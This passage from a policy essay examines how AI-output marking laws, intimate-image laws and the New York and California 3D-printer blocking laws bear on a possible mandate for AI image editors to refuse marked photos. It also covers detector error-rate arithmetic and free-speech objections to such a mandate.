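| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Keep nudification systems off the market | December 2, 2026 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| California AI Transparency Act | Mark AI outputs and offer a detector | August 2, 2026 | $5,000 per violation |
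| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Remove intimate images on request | May 19, 2026 | Civil penalties for platforms, prison for people who publish the images |
| New York printer law | Sell only printers that refuse gun designs | About 2029, if feasible | $5,000 per product |
| California printer law | Sell only printers that refuse gun designs | No fixed date | None stated |

### Laws on marking AI outputs

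Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the pictures, sound, video and text their systems produce, so that software can detect them as artificial. The law firm Freshfields explains that systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The act exempts much open-source AI from its other rules but not from this one. The act also covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU.

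A code of practice describes how companies can meet their duties under the act. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the code is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory. One section covers how AI providers mark and detect AI-generated content, and the other covers the labels that users of AI systems must put on deepfakes and some texts.

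California's law is similar but covers only services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that these services must put a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free detection tool. Only state authorities can enforce the law, so a person harmed by an unmarked fake cannot sue under it.

These rules would help people recognize the stranger's edited picture as AI-generated, but they would not stop an editor from making it. The original photo came from a camera, so it has no such mark, and even if it did, the company would not have to refuse to edit it.

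California's later requirements, in the amending law AB 853, come closer to what a "do not edit" mark would need. From January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data in the content people post and show it to users. From 2028, makers of cameras and other capture devices must embed hidden marks by default, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. Many ordinary photos will then carry a mark, and the largest platforms will have software that reads it. The mark will record where a photo came from but not whether its owner objects to editing. A legislature could add that information to a working system more easily than it could create a new system.

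AB 853 also regulates open models through the websites that distribute them. From January 2027, a site that lets Californians download a model's source code or weights must not knowingly offer a system that fails to mark its outputs, even if the download is free (Mayer Brown, 2025). A law on protective signals could use the same approach, so the state wouldn't have to find every volunteer who publishes a model, but users could still remove the refusal after the download.

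### Laws on removing and preventing intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules.

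The removal duty applies mainly to services where users share their own content. X has to comply, but a separate editing app with no public feed probably does not. The law also applies only after someone has made and published a fake. To use it, the woman in the holiday photo would first have to find the fake.

In July 2026, the EU adopted amendments to the AI Act that added two prohibitions, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. One concerns child sexual abuse material. The other, as Cooley describes it, covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts. According to Your AI Reference, both prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026.

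A company that offers a general image editor in the EU therefore has a strong reason to make it refuse requests to undress people. This is the closest existing AI law comes to requiring refusals, but whether the editor must refuse depends on what the finished picture would show and whether the person consented. As under the Canadian privacy commissioner's finding on Grok, the company has to refuse these edits whether or not the photo carries a mark.

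In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, the British government announced a new offense of supplying tools designed to make intimate images without consent. This wording might not cover a general-purpose image editor, because its makers did not design it for that purpose. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act the same month, which would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share sexual deepfakes of them. Neither measure concerns marks in the original photo.

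### New York's law on 3D printers

A 3D printer can make a toy, a replacement part or much of a gun. A program called a slicer cuts a digital model of the object into thin layers and turns them into instructions, which the printer's built-in software, its firmware, carries out. A detector could run in the firmware or in the slicer, but a detector in the slicer works only if the printer rejects instructions from any other program.

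In May 2026, New York became the first state to require "blocking technology" in 3D printers. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) prohibits selling or delivering a printer in the state without it. A companion section, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines this as technology that checks every file before printing and rejects any that would produce a firearm or illegal firearm parts. The definition of a printer includes machines that cut an object out of a block of material.

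A group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. Sellers must comply with the ban one year after that. If the experts conclude that blocking is not feasible, the state does not have to issue any rules until they decide that it is.

New York may also keep a library of gun designs to supply data for the detector, including scans of guns the police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software developers. Only gunsmiths with both a state and a federal license can buy an unrestricted printer, and they must first ask the attorney general in writing. The law has no exception for open-source firmware.

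### How California's printer bill became weaker

California's AB 2047 was much stricter for most of its time in the legislature than the final law. The table compares the June version with the law of September 26, 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyzes the June version, and CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) gives the text of the law.

| | June version | Final law |
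|---|---|---|
| Start of the ban | December 1, 2029 | One year after the state publishes its requirements |
| Condition | None | A standard from ASTM International that shows blocking is feasible |
| Error rates | The state must set acceptable rates | The state may decide |
| Open-source designs | The state must consider compatible designs | Not mentioned |
| Disabling the blocker to make guns | A crime | Not mentioned |
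| Fine for sellers | Up to $25,000 per violation | None stated |

Starting by July 2027, the California Department of Justice will check every three months whether ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards, has published one for blocking gun designs. If it has, the department gets up to two years to write the state's requirements. If ASTM has not published one by July 2029, the department can stop checking. The ban could begin as late as 2032, or never. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that the ban will not affect machines people already own.

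The bill's treatment of open-source software changed especially sharply. Many owners replace their printer's firmware with a free alternative that anyone can alter. EFF argued in April that the original bill would effectively make this a crime, because it punished anyone who disabled the blocker. The Assembly then allowed open-source tools if they included a compliant detector, which EFF considered an unrealistic demand on volunteers. The final law doesn't punish owners for changing the firmware, but it still applies to manufacturers who sell printers with open firmware. Whether those printers comply will depend on how much tamper resistance the state requires.

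The same question troubled GNU Radio's developers under the broadcast flag rules. Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* would have required blocking that could stop "a user with significant technical skill", while the FCC had required protection only against ordinary users. Software that users can freely alter could hardly meet the Washington standard. The bill died in March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

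### Whether printers can recognize a gun

Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, argues that the technology already exists and that printer makers only need to use it. It reports that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. In ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an employee of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, calls the method mature and ready for this use.

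Critics answer that a gun part's shape does not reveal its purpose. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) asks how a detector could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a real weapon from a replica. *California* (2026), by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, cites 3D-printing professionals who say nobody can build the required technology. Even Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

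As supporters say, software can probably recognize a known design and close copies of it. But someone who wants to print a gun can change the design until the printer accepts it, and a detector loose enough to catch every altered version would reject many harmless parts. A "do not edit" watermark avoids part of this difficulty because the detector only has to find a deliberately added pattern, not determine what an object is for.

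EFF's other objections apply more directly to AI. It warns that a blocking system could expand from guns to copyrighted designs or political speech, and that printers might send every design to the manufacturer for checking. An online image editor already receives every photo its users edit, so adding a detector would reveal little more to the company. People who run an editor on their own computers would lose much more privacy if the law made their software query an outside registry.

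Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will change their printers for all markets because New York and California are so large. EFF predicts the same because it thinks maintaining separate versions would not be cost-effective. A state law on AI editors might have less effect outside that state, since an online service can limit a rule to users there.

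### What a valid mandate would need

A mandate for protective signals would have to come from a body with authority over AI models. The broadcast flag failed because the FCC had no authority over what receivers did with a program after transmission. The New York and California legislatures avoided this problem by imposing the duty on sellers directly. In Europe, regulators could not simply extend Article 50 to protective signals, because it covers what AI systems produce, not which photos they accept.

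Developers would also need a published technical standard that specified the mark, how to detect it and which uses it forbade. California left the first step to ASTM, which gives anyone who opposes the printer law a reason to delay the standard. An AI mandate that waited for a standards body could have the same weakness if AI companies helped write the standard. New York's approach is less vulnerable to delay because the state chooses the experts and sets a deadline, although those experts can also suspend the mandate.

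The acceptable error rate is harder to set than it seems. California's June version required limits on both false positives and false negatives, and sensibly prohibited the state from demanding that detectors miss nothing. But no fixed false-positive rate suits both common and rare marks. Suppose a regulator wants no more than a share *s* of all refusals to be mistakes. If *p* is again the share of uploads with a mark and *d* the share of marked photos that the detector catches, the false-positive rate *f* must satisfy

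*f* ≤ [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [*d p* / (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a detector catches 95% of marked photos and at most one refusal in ten may be a mistake. If 1% of uploads are marked, the share of unmarked photos it wrongly flags, *f*, can be at most about 1 in 940. If only 0.01% are marked, the limit is about 1 in 95,000. A regulator would therefore do better to limit the share of refusals that are mistakes and let the required detector accuracy follow from that. The regulator would need regular audits, because companies cannot tell from their refusals alone which ones were wrong.

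Models released openly or from abroad need their own rule. The law could apply to any company that offers a service locally, wherever its headquarters are, as the AI Act does. It could also extend California's duty on download sites. These measures would not cover people who run a model privately, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to punish them for removing the refusal. California's abandoned offense applied only to people who intended to make firearms. A comparable offense for AI would apply only to people who removed the refusal to make an unlawful picture. In many places, making or publishing the worst of these pictures is already a crime.

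### Free expression and lawful edits

In the United States, opponents would probably challenge such a mandate under the First Amendment. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2047 considers whether requiring manufacturers to include certain software is compelled speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that people who distribute code for printing guns must show that it has an expressive purpose. The committee concluded that the blocking software was arguably functional and that the outcome of a challenge was uncertain.

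A mandate for protective signals would be harder to defend than one for printers. The committee noted that printers would block only guns that were already illegal to make in California without a license. But many edits of a marked photo are lawful, and some are speech that courts protect strongly. A politician could mark every official portrait and so keep satirists from using mainstream editors to make fun of it. A newspaper might need to blur a bystander's face in a marked picture, and a researcher might need to edit marked photos to test how easily the mark comes off.

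Laws on marking outputs can accommodate uses such as satire and art more easily than refusals can. Under Article 50, an obviously satirical or artistic deepfake still needs a disclosure, but its maker can place the disclosure where it does not spoil the work. A refusal cannot be adjusted in this way, because the user gets either the edit or nothing.

Lawmakers could write exceptions. California's printer law protects people who share gun designs solely to develop and test blocking technology, and an AI mandate could similarly protect researchers who test detectors. Parody and journalism are harder to exempt because neither requires a license that an image editor could check, as New York can for a gunsmith buying a printer. The editor could let users proceed after declaring a lawful purpose, and keep a record in case of a complaint. The stranger with the holiday photo could still lie, but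 the record would be evidence against him.
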